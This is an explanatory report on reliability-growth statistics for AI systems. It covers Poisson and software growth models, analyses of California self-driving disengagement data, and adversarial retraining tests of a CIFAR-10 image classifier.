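# Assessing the reliability of vision, language and medical AI systems with failure-event and reliability-growth methods

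## Failures, exposure and reliability growth: the concepts and the basic models

Reliability engineering estimates how often a system fails in use, how long it runs between failures, and whether repairs make failures rarer. It does this by comparing records of failures with records of use. Engineers developed the methods for machines and electronic parts, and by the 1970s software engineers had adapted them to programs, which contain mistakes but don't wear out. More recently, statisticians have applied them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, starting with test records from self-driving cars. In principle, the methods could also apply to a vision system that sorts images, a language model that answers questions, or medical software that reads scans.

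### Reliability and accuracy

In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) identify three elements of this definition: failure, time and environment. An analyst has to define each one for each system. Time can be measured by usage instead of by the clock. Miles driven are a better measure for a car, and Hong and colleagues suggest the number of calls for an algorithm that runs only on request.

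Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test items with known answers that a system gets right on the day of the test. It is a different quantity from reliability. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a parallel distinction for manufactured goods, describing quality as a "snapshot" at the start of a product's life and reliability as a "motion picture" of its daily operation.

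A system with a high benchmark score may still be unlikely to complete a long run of requests without error. If a system that scores 99% on a benchmark also errs on 1% of requests in real use, at random and independently, its chance of handling 100 requests in a row without error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. This result depends mostly on those assumptions, which may not hold. Users may make harder requests than the benchmark contains, errors may cluster on one kind of request, and the vendor may replace the model.

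Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, argue that time may matter less for generative systems such as chatbots, and that the measure should be the overall error rate on the tasks they are given. This is reasonable for one-off questions, but an error rate describes reliability only if we know which requests it covers and over how much use it held.

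### The vocabulary, on an office printer

A *failure event* is an occasion when the system does not do what its users require, under a definition fixed in advance. For an office printer, the definition might include every paper jam but exclude faint print. A *fault* is the defect that causes the failure, such as a worn roller, and one fault can cause fifty jams. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) similarly defines a software failure as an output that departs from the requirements, and a fault as the set of instructions that programmers must change to prevent the failure from recurring.

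*Exposure* is the amount of use over which the office counts failures, here the number of pages printed. A *demand* is one request for service, here one print job. The *oracle* is the person or process that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Identifying a jam takes little judgment because the printer stops. If faint pages also count as failures, someone has to look at each page, and two colleagues may disagree.

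The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the printer's demands and conditions in actual use, for example 80% letters, 15% address labels and 5% photographs. The *probability of failure per demand* is the chance that a job drawn at random from that mix fails. It could be much higher in another office that uses an identical printer mostly for labels. The *configuration* is everything that determines the machine's behaviour, such as its model, firmware, toner and paper. For a language system, it includes the model version, the prompts, any documents the system retrieves, its tools and filters, and the software and hardware that run it.

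*Intensity* is the expected number of failure events per unit of exposure at a given moment, for example two printer jams per thousand pages this week. If a technician's visits reduce that to half a jam per thousand pages, the printer shows *reliability growth*. A log of the page count at every jam, together with the periods when someone kept the log, is *recurrent-event data*.

The term "failure rate" is ambiguous. NIST reserves it for items that are not repaired, such as light bulbs, where it means the rate at which the surviving bulbs burn out. For a system that is repaired after each failure, NIST uses "rate of occurrence of failures", which is the intensity just defined.

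### Which data call for which model

The form of the record largely settles the choice of model. The pairings below follow Hong and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues.

| Record | Everyday example | Usual model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether one print job came out | Bernoulli distribution, with logistic regression where conditions vary |
| Count | Jams this month | Poisson distribution |
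| Time to first failure | Hours until a light bulb burns out | Weibull or lognormal distribution |
| Recurrent events | Page count at every jam of one printer | Nonhomogeneous Poisson process, or a renewal process |
| Gradual degradation | Tread depth of a tyre, measured monthly | A curve for each unit, plus measurement error |

NIST gives a worked case of time to first failure. A company makes fuel pumps whose lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, under which the share failed by time $t$ is

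$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\eta)^{\beta}}.$$

A pump that runs 800 hours a year has about a 30% chance of failing within five years if the shape is $\beta = 1.5$ and the scale is $\eta = 8{,}000$ hours. The risk rises with age when the shape is above 1 and stays constant when it is exactly 1, which is the case the Poisson process below starts from.

With degradation data, the analyst fits a curve to each unit's measurements and counts a failure when the curve crosses a threshold chosen beforehand. Zheng and colleagues say such data are common in traditional reliability work but have not yet been seen for AI. Hong and colleagues note that AI models can perform worse after deployment as conditions change. Both can be true, because a model can decline without anyone measuring it at regular intervals.

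Detail that is not recorded at the time can rarely be recovered later. Failure times show which units passed and which failed, but a pass/fail tally cannot be used to reconstruct the times. Similarly, a note that a tyre fell below the legal tread depth in March does not show how fast it was wearing. For repeated failures, the most direct summary is the mean cumulative function, which is the average number of failures per unit up to a given age. ReliaGrowR's *Repairable Systems Analysis*, the documentation of a statistical software package, treats this function as an estimate that assumes no particular formula and can be compared with a fitted model.

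### Censoring

When a test ends, some units have not yet failed. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*, meaning that the failure time is known only to fall after observation stopped.

Suppose we test five copies of a speech-recognition device for up to 1,000 hours, stopping each at its first crash. Three crash, after 200, 500 and 900 hours, and the other two are still running at the end. Averaging only the three crash times gives 533 hours, which is far too low because it leaves out the two devices that ran longest. Treating those two as if they had crashed at 1,000 hours gives an average of 720 hours, which is still too low.

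The correct treatment gives each unit credit for exactly what the testers saw. A unit that failed at time $t$ contributes the probability density of failing then, $f(t)$, and a censored unit contributes the probability of lasting at least that long, $1 - F(t)$. Multiplying the contributions gives the likelihood, and the best estimate is the parameter value that makes the likelihood largest. With a constant crash rate $\lambda$, the five devices give

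$$L(\lambda) = \lambda^{3} e^{-3600\lambda},$$

where 3,600 is the total number of hours that all five ran. The maximum falls at $\lambda = 3/3600$, or one crash per 1,200 hours. The survivors add nothing to the numerator and 2,000 hours to the denominator. This is why a failure count without its exposure is so hard to interpret: the hours in which nothing happened are evidence too.

### The Poisson process, step by step

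If each call to a system fails independently with probability 0.002, the expected number of failures in 1,000 calls is two, and the probability of no failures is $0.998^{1000}$, about 13.5%.

The exposure can be divided into ever thinner slices. In a slice of width $h$, the chance of one failure is $\lambda h$, the chance of two or more is negligible, and the outcome is independent of the other slices. A stretch of length $t$ contains $t/h$ slices, so the chance that it has no failures is $(1-\lambda h)^{t/h}$, which approaches $e^{-\lambda t}$ as the slices shrink. At constant intensity, reliability as defined above, the probability of failure-free performance over exposure $t$, is therefore $e^{-\lambda t}$. With two failures expected, this is $e^{-2}$, again about 13.5%.

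The same slicing gives the chance of exactly $d$ failures:

$$\Pr[N(t) = d] = \frac{(\lambda t)^{d}}{d!}\, e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If weekly failure counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, about 5% of weeks will have five or more failures, so one such week is weak evidence that anything has changed. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. Real counts often vary more than that because failures cluster or units differ, and this excess variation is called *overdispersion*.

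A constant $\lambda$ suits a system that nobody alters and whose use stays the same. Musa and Ackerman's example is the software built permanently into a computer terminal. For a system under repair, the intensity has to move. Let $\lambda(u)$ be the intensity at exposure $u$. The expected number of failures between $s$ and $t$ is then the area under the curve,

$$\Lambda(s,t) = \int_s^t \lambda(u)\,du,$$

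and the count in that stretch follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\Lambda(s,t)$. If the intensity falls in a straight line from two failures per thousand calls to one over 10,000 calls, the expected total is 15. Counts in separate stretches stay independent. This is the *nonhomogeneous Poisson process*, or NHPP.

Fitting one works much as it did for the five devices. For a single system observed up to exposure $\tau$, with failures at $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the likelihood is

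$$L = \left[\prod_{j=1}^{n} \lambda(t_j)\right] e^{-\Lambda(0,\tau)}.$$

The likelihood includes the intensity at the time of each recorded failure. The exponential term accounts for the whole observation period, including the time after the last failure.

### Growth models and the faults behind them

A *software reliability growth model* (SRGM) is a formula for the expected cumulative number of failures during testing and repair, which engineers use to predict later failures. These models supply the intensity curve for an NHPP. In *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, a report for NASA, Miller (1985) derived three of the standard curves from a single account of how testing reveals faults, although their formulas look unrelated.

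In that account a program starts with some collection of faults, and fault $i$ produces failures at its own rate $\lambda_i$. Programmers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. By exposure $t$, fault $i$ has shown itself with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}$, so the expected number of failures and the intensity are

$$M(t) = \sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}\right), \qquad m(t) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

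Faults with high rates tend to surface early, and removing them reduces the failure intensity most, while rarer faults remain longer. The shape of the growth curve depends on how the rates are spread across faults, and the three models differ in what they assume about that spread.

**Goel-Okumoto: all faults equally easy to trigger.** Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, built their software model on an NHPP. Let $a$ be the expected number of faults at the start and $b$ the detection rate of each. As Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*, sets out the derivation, failures arrive in proportion to the faults still undetected:

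$$m'(t) = b\,[a - m(t)], \quad m(0) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(t) = a\left(1 - e^{-bt}\right).$$

Here $m(t)$ is the expected cumulative count, its derivative $abe^{-bt}$ is the intensity, and $ae^{-bt}$ faults remain on average.

Suppose a system has 100 initial faults and a detection rate of 0.02 per thousand calls, so that each fault affects about one call in 50,000. Testing begins at an intensity of $100 \times 0.02 = 2$ failures per thousand calls. After 50,000 calls, $t = 50$ and $bt = 1$, so the expected number of failures is $100(1 - e^{-1})$, or about 63. About 37 faults remain, and the intensity has fallen to $0.02 \times 36.8$, or about 0.74 per thousand calls. The next 50,000 calls should expose only 23 more faults, and reaching an intensity of 0.1 per thousand would take about 150,000 calls in total.

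The 63 is an average. Under the Poisson assumption, the actual count has a standard deviation of about 8. The older Jelinski-Moranda model has the same average curve but assumes exactly 100 initial faults, which reduces the standard deviation to just under 5. Miller showed that when the parameters are unknown, no statistical test on a single debugging run can tell the two families of model apart.

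In practice, engineers estimate $a$ and $b$ from the observed failures. Musa and Ackerman fitted this curve, which they call the basic execution-time model, to 98 failures from a system test that had used about 11 hours of processor time. They estimated that the total would eventually reach 105 failures, with an upper 95% limit of 115. They estimated the current intensity at 0.85 failures per processor hour, with an upper 95% limit of 1.47. Because the testers had avoided repeating similar cases, Musa and Ackerman assumed that failures arrived twice as fast as they would in the field, and corrected for this. Such *testing compression* in software resembles the *accelerated test*, which applies heavier use or harsher conditions than normal to produce failures sooner.

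**Musa-Okumoto: some faults much easier to trigger than others.** Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, proposed a curve without a ceiling:

$$\mu(t) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(\lambda_0 \theta t + 1), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_0 \theta t + 1}.$$

The starting intensity is $\lambda_0$, and $\theta$ governs how quickly repairs lose their effect. As a function of failures so far, the intensity is $\lambda_0 e^{-\theta\mu}$. Each repair therefore removes a constant fraction of the remaining intensity, whereas a repair in the Goel-Okumoto model removes a constant amount. Repairs fix the faults that users hit often first and rare ones later. Musa and Ackerman recommend the model when the operational profile is very uneven, because faults in heavily used functions show up long before those in rarely used ones.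 In Miller's derivation, this curve requires an unlimited number of increasingly rare faults.

**The power law: a straight line on logarithmic paper.** This curve comes from hardware. J. T. Duane described in 1964 a pattern in which the cumulative number of failures, plotted against cumulative test time with both axes logarithmic, falls on a straight line. In symbols,

$$M(t) = c\,t^{k}, \qquad m(t) = c\,k\,t^{k-1}.$$

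According to NIST's *NHPP power law*, the system improves when the exponent $k$ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller $k$ means faster improvement. With $k = 0.5$, failures double only when exposure quadruples. In the 1970s, L. H. Crow turned Duane's line from a pattern on a chart into the intensity of an NHPP. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, part of the documentation for a commercial reliability package, explains that this statistical version lets engineers calculate confidence intervals and test the fit.

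Two quite different models lead to this formula. In Miller's model, fault rates are spread so widely that the number of faults above a given rate follows a power law. HBK's *Practical methods for analyzing the reliability of repairable systems* describes a model without debugging. The time to first failure follows a Weibull distribution, and every repair is minimal, meaning that it returns the machine to the state it was in just before it failed. Any improvement in this second model comes with age alone, so a good power-law fit doesn't prove that repairs improved reliability.

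Choosing between the curves matters most for prediction. Continue the example, and set the parameters so that all three models agree at 50,000 calls on both the expected count (63) and the intensity (0.74 per thousand calls). That takes $\lambda_0 \approx 2.45$ and $\theta \approx 0.019$ for Musa-Okumoto, and $k \approx 0.58$ and $c \approx 6.5$ for the power law. By 200,000 calls they have separated:

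| Model | Expected failures by 200,000 calls | Intensity then, per thousand calls |
|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 98 | 0.04 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 123 | 0.24 |
| Power law | 142 | 0.41 |

The earlier record would do little to show which forecast to trust. At 25,000 calls the three curves give 39, 41 and 42 expected failures, and the actual count varies by about six either way by chance alone. Miller made the general point that, over a finite period of testing, a model that assumes infinitely many faults can fit data from a program with finitely many faults better than the true model does.

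### What the models take for granted

An analyst who fits any of these curves and uses it to predict relies on the following conditions.

- **Defined failures.** Someone has specified what counts as a failure before counting begins, and the oracle applies that definition in the same way throughout. Musa and Ackerman also advise separate severity classes, since some failures matter more than others.
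- **Recorded exposure.** Every failure has a position on the scale of use, and the record covers use without failures. Where nobody can measure use directly, a count of commands or transactions can stand in for it.
- **Stable use.** The operational profile stays the same during testing and afterwards, and test cases occur as often as they would in the field, apart from any compression that the analyst corrects for. Apart from repairs, the configuration stays the same too.
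- **Independent counts.** The number of failures in one stretch has no influence on the number in the next, and failures arrive one at a time. Hsieh, Jeng and Kvam (2018) relaxed the second part with a model in which several faults can appear at the same moment. In Miller's account the faults must also act separately, so that removing one leaves the rates of the others alone.
- **Repairs that help.** In the Goel-Okumoto model, programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure and introduce no new ones. Musa and Ackerman are less strict: a correction may be imperfect, and it may come late so long as nobody counts repeats of the same failure in the meantime.

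## The self-driving test study and what a transfer to other systems requires

Companies that build AI systems usually keep their failure records private. Self-driving cars in California are an exception because the state made companies report how often their test cars left autonomous mode and how far each car had driven. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used those reports to fit reliability growth models to an AI system on public roads. The 2022 journal version lists Min first, so later papers cite the study as Min and colleagues.

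### The California records

Since 2014 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has let companies test autonomous cars on public roads with a driver ready to take over. Companies had to report *disengagements*. The rule then in force, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a technology failure was detected or when safe operation required it.

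Until December 2017 the reports gave only monthly totals. After that they gave the date of each disengagement and the car involved, so analysts could treat each car as a unit with recurrent events. Hong and colleagues studied four companies that had tested extensively on public roads, using reports from the 24 months between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies' 482 cars drove about 4.3 million miles and disengaged 479 times.

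| Company | Cars | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per thousand miles | Fitted rate per thousand miles, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 | 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.225 | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.593 | constant at about 0.6 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, so comparisons need to account for mileage. Even the rates are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because Cruise tested in San Francisco and Zoox in the city's downtown, and the data don't include the road type or speed at each event.

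### How the study modelled them

The model is a nonhomogeneous Poisson process with the mileage built in. For car $i$ on day $t$, the intensity is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,x_i(t),$$

where $x_i(t)$ is the distance driven that day in thousands of miles and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the company's rate per thousand miles on that date. Companies reported mileage by month, so Hong and colleagues spread it evenly over the days. If $\lambda_0$ is 0.1, a car that drives 50 miles in a day has an expected 0.005 disengagements, and a parked car has none. Miles measure the exposure here, but the rate itself changes with the calendar. The curve therefore describes the state of a company's technology on a given date and not the age of any one car.

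The self-driving test study fitted three formulas for the cumulative curve: Musa-Okumoto, Weibull and Gompertz. The Weibull growth model adds a shape parameter to the Goel-Okumoto curve. The Gompertz model has an S-shaped cumulative curve, so its rate can rise before it falls. The study also fitted a *spline*, which adds up several smooth rising curves with non-negative weights, so its shape can follow the data. It compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter, with lower values being better.

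Of the three formulas, Gompertz fit best for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI, and Musa-Okumoto for Zoox, where it reduced to a constant rate. For Waymo, the choice among the formulas hardly matters because their AIC values are within one point of each other. The spline's AIC was more than 13 points lower than any of theirs, which suggests that Waymo's rate changed in ways that none of the simple curves followed.

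To measure uncertainty, Hong and colleagues refitted the spline many times, giving every car a new random weight each time. The result calls for caution because only Cruise had more than 200 cars. In their own simulations with fewer than about 200 cars, the 95% bands contained the true curve less often than they should, and a slightly wrong formula usually passed the check.

The study also tested whether some cars were worse than others in the same fleet. The *gamma frailty* model multiplies each car's intensity by its own random factor, with a mean of one, and the test checks whether that factor varies between cars. The p-values ranged from 0.84 to nearly 1, so the data showed no sign of differences between cars once mileage and date were in the model.

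Hong and colleagues concluded from the fitted curves that the cars' overall reliability improved over the two years, except at Zoox. Put into the Gompertz formula, the published Waymo estimates give about 0.076 disengagements per thousand miles at the start, 0.094 around the eighth month and 0.056 at the end, rather than a simple drop from "0.1 to 0.05". The early rise is uncertain because the confidence intervals on the parameters also allow a steady fall.

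### Why Waymo's improvement disappears in the reanalysis

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, went back to the same files with a coarser model. They added up each company's disengagements by month and assumed that the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage every month:

$$N_{mt} \sim \text{Poisson}\!\left(x_{mt}\,e^{\alpha_m + \beta_m t}\right).$$

Here $N_{mt}$ is the count for company $m$ in month $t$, $x_{mt}$ is the mileage, and $\beta_m$ is the trend. They then measured overdispersion with a factor $\phi$, which compares the scatter of the monthly counts around the fitted trend with the scatter a Poisson model predicts. It should be near 1. Where it is larger, the *quasi-Poisson* correction multiplies the standard error of the trend by $\sqrt{\phi}$. The ranges below use the corrected standard errors.

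| Company | Dispersion $\phi$ | Change in rate per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's estimated change over a year ranges from a fall of nearly half to a rise of 13%. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor Waymo rather than reporting progress. The evidence was weak even before correcting for overdispersion, with a slope about 1.9 standard errors from zero. The correction reduces that to about 1.3.

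The two papers' findings differ partly because the first described the shape of the best-fitting curve, which can slope downward by chance, while the second tested whether the slope could be zero. The findings also depend on the choice of curve. If Waymo's rate rose for eight months and then fell, a model that allows only one constant percentage change will average the two movements into a weak decline and count some of the misfit as overdispersion.

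The first paper found no extra variation between cars, while the second found twice the expected variation in Waymo's monthly counts, and both can be right. Suppose a faulty software release goes out to the whole fleet in March. Every car then has more failures that month, so the frailty test finds no difference between cars, but the March total is far above the trend. Pan and colleagues suggest clustered months, changes in the fleet and a changing mix of routes as possible causes of the extra monthly variation. They also acknowledge that their correction widens the error bars without explaining the scatter.

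Pony AI's disengagement rate still declines after the correction, but the steep part of the decline is based on very little driving. During the first 200 days, all of the company's disengagements came from two cars that each drove about 10 miles a day. At that pace, the two cars together would have driven about 4,000 miles, or 2% of the company's two-year total. The starting rate of 10 disengagements per thousand miles comes from several events over those few miles. The whole early curve moved whenever the random reweighting changed the weight of those two cars, so the uncertainty band is very wide. None of the three formulas fit Pony AI's counts well.

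The frailty test offers little reassurance on this point. If those two cars did most of the early driving, their effect is hard to separate from that of the date, and a model with a time trend will attribute the high rate to the date. Refitting the model without the two cars would show how much of the improvement remains.

### A human decision in place of a failure

Many disengagements happen because a person decided to take over. A nervous driver may intervene when the car would have continued safely, and the intervention still counts as an event. If the car does something dangerous and the driver doesn't react, the record shows no disengagement. Pan and colleagues call the disengagement a "human-gated surrogate" for this reason.

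The objection applies to trends as well as levels. Suppose drivers took control 20 times in 100,000 miles, but only 10 times over the same distance a year later because they had grown used to the car. The fitted intensity would halve even though the software had not changed. An analyst with only the mileage and event dates could not distinguish this from real reliability growth.

Hong and colleagues accept that the disengagement rate is a proxy. They defend it on the grounds that responsibility for a collision is hard to establish, that earlier researchers had used disengagements for the same reason, and that a lower rate would indicate a more reliable system. That is a fair reason to prefer disengagements to collisions, but it doesn't establish that disengagements rise and fall with failures. They also say that future work needs data on speed, surroundings and vehicle model. Collisions would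 not be an easy substitute, because the public collision data identify the company but not the individual car. Pan and colleagues also warn against adding the two kinds of event together without a model of severity.

California has since abandoned the measure. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The California DMV wrote in its statement of reasons that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The old rule's definition seems narrower than that, so companies may well have disagreed about what to report.

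Companies must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Automotive Fleet lists vehicle immobilizations, hard braking and miles travelled among the other new data. The new event is closer to an engineering failure than a disengagement is, though it still requires a driver to step in. Analysts cannot simply join counts of this event to the disengagement counts in earlier California DMV reports, which cover more than 9 million test miles for December 2024 to November 2025 alone.

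### The SMART framework

Hong and colleagues end the driving study by proposing the same models for other AI systems, given a suitable definition of events and of the time scale. For cars, a regulator had already defined the event, and distance driven measured the exposure, but for other systems someone has to choose both the event and the measure of exposure.

A separate overview of AI reliability by Hong and colleagues, from an overlapping team, organises the work under the acronym SMART: structure, metrics, analysis of failure causes, reliability assessment and test planning. For a shop's chatbot that answers questions about refunds, the analyst first maps the *structure*, which includes the language model, the document search, the hardware, and how these depend on each other and on the customers. The analyst then chooses *metrics*. Hong and colleagues find no universal metric for a single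 algorithm but consider event rates suitable for most whole systems, so the analyst might count wrong refund answers per thousand questions. The *analysis of failure causes* covers the operating environment, the data and the model, alone or in combination. An outdated policy document is a data problem, and a newly launched product is a change in the environment. *Reliability assessment* means fitting reliability models and making predictions. *Test planning* means choosing tests, including accelerated ones, that produce the most information for their cost.

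For the assessment step, the overview separates what happens to a system from how well the system copes. Let $\lambda_j(t)$ be the rate at which troublesome situations of type $j$ arrive, and $p_j$ the probability that one of them causes a failure. The failure intensity is then

$$\lambda(t) = \sum_j \lambda_j(t)\,p_j.$$

Suppose that 50 of every thousand questions put to the chatbot are about new products, and it gets 20% of them wrong. Another 5 are questions on which its documents conflict, and it gets 60% of those wrong. That makes $10 + 3 = 13$ failures per thousand questions. If the shop launches twice as many products and questions about them double, the failure intensity rises to 23 per thousand, although the chatbot is no worse. The California data had no measure of how often cars met difficult situations, so a falling disengagement rate could be due to better software or easier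 roads.

The overview also states that some errors in an AI algorithm may be impossible to remove, so its failure rate may not approach zero however long testing lasts. It cites a model that Bastani and Chen proposed in 1990, in which some failures become less frequent while others continue at a fixed rate. The Goel-Okumoto model would give too optimistic a forecast for such a system because it assumes that the failure rate approaches zero.

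### Filling in the definitions

Pan and colleagues identify which terms in the classical methods need a new meaning. Exposure can be miles, task-hours or tool calls. Repair can be retraining, a revised policy or tighter limits on what the system may do. The table applies these ideas to four kinds of system, with the California cars for comparison. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools.

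| System | Unit | Failure event | Exposure | Oracle | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test car | One car | Disengagement | Miles | The driver, or the car's own fault detection | Software changes, missing from the data |
| Image classifier | One installed copy and its camera | Wrong label | Images | Labels from people who viewed the images | Retraining on missed cases |
| Language-model service | One customer's configuration | Answer that contradicts the source documents | Requests or conversations | Raters who check a random sample | New prompt, corrected documents or new model version |
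| Agent | One deployment with its tools and permissions | Action outside its permissions, or a task left in the wrong state | Tool calls or task-hours | Check of the action log and the end result | Narrower permissions or a stricter approval step |
| Diagnostic system | One hospital's installation | Missed or false finding | Scans or patients | Specialist panel, or a later confirmed diagnosis | Retraining or a new alarm threshold |

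The oracle is probably the hardest column to fill. A test driver sits in the car for every mile, so the record covers all of the exposure, even if the driver's judgment is imperfect. But nobody reads every conversation on a language-model service. If only the failures that customers complain about are recorded, every unnoticed false answer counts as a success.

The choice of exposure can change the conclusion. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls an hour and fails once in 1,000 calls, and a new version is equally reliable per call but makes 100 calls an hour. Failures per task-hour double, while failures per tool call stay the same. An operator who wants to know how often staff must intervene needs the rate per task-hour. The rate per tool call is the better guide to whether the new version is more error-prone.

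The tests for variation compare units, such as the hundreds of cars in a fleet that drive on different roads. Copies of one language model share the same faults, so running a thousand of them adds exposure but no independent evidence about other models. Separate customers or hospitals make better units because their demands and settings differ.

The driving data included no software versions to show when repairs were made, so the study had to use calendar time instead. Even Cruise's clear decline cannot be traced to a particular change. Pan and colleagues ask that each change to the model, prompt, policy or tools be recorded as a repair, so that analysts can compare failure rates before and after it. After such a change, they also treat earlier test results as possibly out of date until the affected parts have passed new tests.

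### Whether time is the right scale

Zheng and colleagues prefer an overall error rate, without a time scale, for generative systems. This preference bears directly on the condition that the driving study set for a transfer to other systems. It is easiest to assess if we separate two uses of time in the driving model. Time measures exposure, for which requests or tool calls can easily replace miles. It also orders the events, so that a trend can appear.

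When a chatbot with a fixed configuration answers unrelated questions, the order of the questions carries no information, so a growth curve adds nothing to an error rate. Order matters when a vendor replaces the model, someone edits the documents or customers start asking about something new, because the error rate then depends on when the analyst measures it. Order also matters within a long conversation or task, where an early mistake can cause later ones.

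A time scale can also be one in name only. In one of the classifier datasets that Zheng and colleagues distribute, the "failure time" is the misclassified image's position in the test sequence. If the images are in an arbitrary order, the gaps between failures are arbitrary too.

### DR-AIR, a shared collection of data

The classifier data are part of DR-AIR, a repository that Zheng and colleagues set up because academic researchers had so little reliability data. Companies consider such data proprietary, and universities often lack their own test facilities. DR-AIR is free to use on GitHub, and each dataset has a folder with the files and a description of their origin and variables. The repository includes the California disengagement, mileage and collision records, laboratory data on classifiers, simulator data on car perception modules, and a cleaned set of AI incident reports.

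Pan and colleagues found no records from language-model agents in DR-AIR, which they used for their reanalysis. They ask for field logs that link each failure to the amount of use, the software version, the tools and memory involved, the severity and the repair that followed. They argue that with such logs, engineers could fit the existing Poisson and growth models to agents without inventing new statistical methods.

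## Laboratory tests of image classifiers and perception modules

In a laboratory, testers know which version of a system they are running, how many inputs it has received and the right answer to each one. Of these, the California reports gave only the exposure, in miles. But testers also choose the inputs, which affects the failure rate they measure. The hard part of every experiment below is working out what that rate implies for normal use.

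### A classifier attacked and retrained

The most direct attempt to carry reliability growth models over to a classifier comes from Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Zheng and colleagues, who distribute the data, describe four steps:

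1. Train a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, on 50,000 of the images until it reaches a preset accuracy such as 70%.
2. Use the other 10,000 images to make *adversarial examples*, which are images altered so that the network gets them wrong.
3. Mix altered and clean images, run the network on the mixture and count the misclassifications.
4. Retrain the network on the mixture and repeat, for example for 30 rounds.

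The altered images came from two attacks. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) calculates how the network's loss, a measure of its error on an image, would respond to a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel value by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the loss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps and pulls the image back whenever it strays too far from the original. Each run used 5,000 attacks, and the data record the percentage made with each method. In his thesis, Faddi (2023), in *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning*, describes the procedure as a min-max game, in which the attacks push the number of failures up and retraining pushes it down.

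Some of the noise is extreme because Faddi and colleagues drew $\varepsilon$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If pixel values also run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, an FGSM attack at $\varepsilon = 1$ drives almost every value to one end of the scale, erasing the original picture. A person couldn't name the object either, but a wrong answer still counts as a failure because the oracle is the original label. Researchers who study alterations too small to notice often limit $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, about 0.03, on these images, and only about 3% of draws from the full range would fall below that. The dataset groups its runs by range of $\varepsilon$, so an analyst can examine the milder attacks separately.

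### The growth model with covariates

Faddi and colleagues treated each round as a test interval and modelled the cumulative number of misclassifications. Their growth model includes *covariates*, which are measured conditions that might explain why one round produces more failures than another. The expected total by round $t$ is

$$m(t;x) = \omega \sum_{l=1}^{t} \left[1 - (1-h(l))^{g(x_l)}\right] \prod_{s=1}^{l-1} (1-h(s))^{g(x_s)}.$$

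The terms have the following meanings.

- $\omega$ is the number of failures that endless testing would eventually reveal.
- $h(l)$ is the baseline chance that round $l$ reveals a failure that earlier rounds missed.
- $g(x_l) = \exp(\beta_1 x_{l1} + \dots + \beta_k x_{lk})$ adjusts that chance for the covariates in round $l$, such as the noise level or the share of FGSM attacks. A value of 2 has the same effect as two baseline rounds in one.
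- The bracket is the adjusted chance of discovery in round $l$, and the product is the chance that no earlier round made the discovery.

Suppose $\omega = 100$ and $h = 0.1$ in every round. With $g = 1$, the first round reveals 10 failures and the second reveals 9. If stronger noise raises $g$ to 2 in the second round, the chance of discovery there becomes $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, and the round reveals $100 \times 0.9 \times 0.19$, or about 17. The terms of the sum cancel in pairs, which leaves a simpler form:

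$$m(t;x) = \omega\left[1 - \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1-h(s))^{g(x_s)}\right].$$

With constant $h$ and no covariates, this is the Goel-Okumoto curve in discrete steps.

Faddi and colleagues tried six formulas for $h$, which differ in how the chance of discovery changes from round to round. For each formula, they selected covariates by stepwise search, estimated the parameters from 90% of the data and predicted the remaining 10%. The type III discrete Weibull and truncated logistic formulas gave the two best fits. Faddi and colleagues report that models with covariates described the discovery of misclassifications more accurately than models without them.

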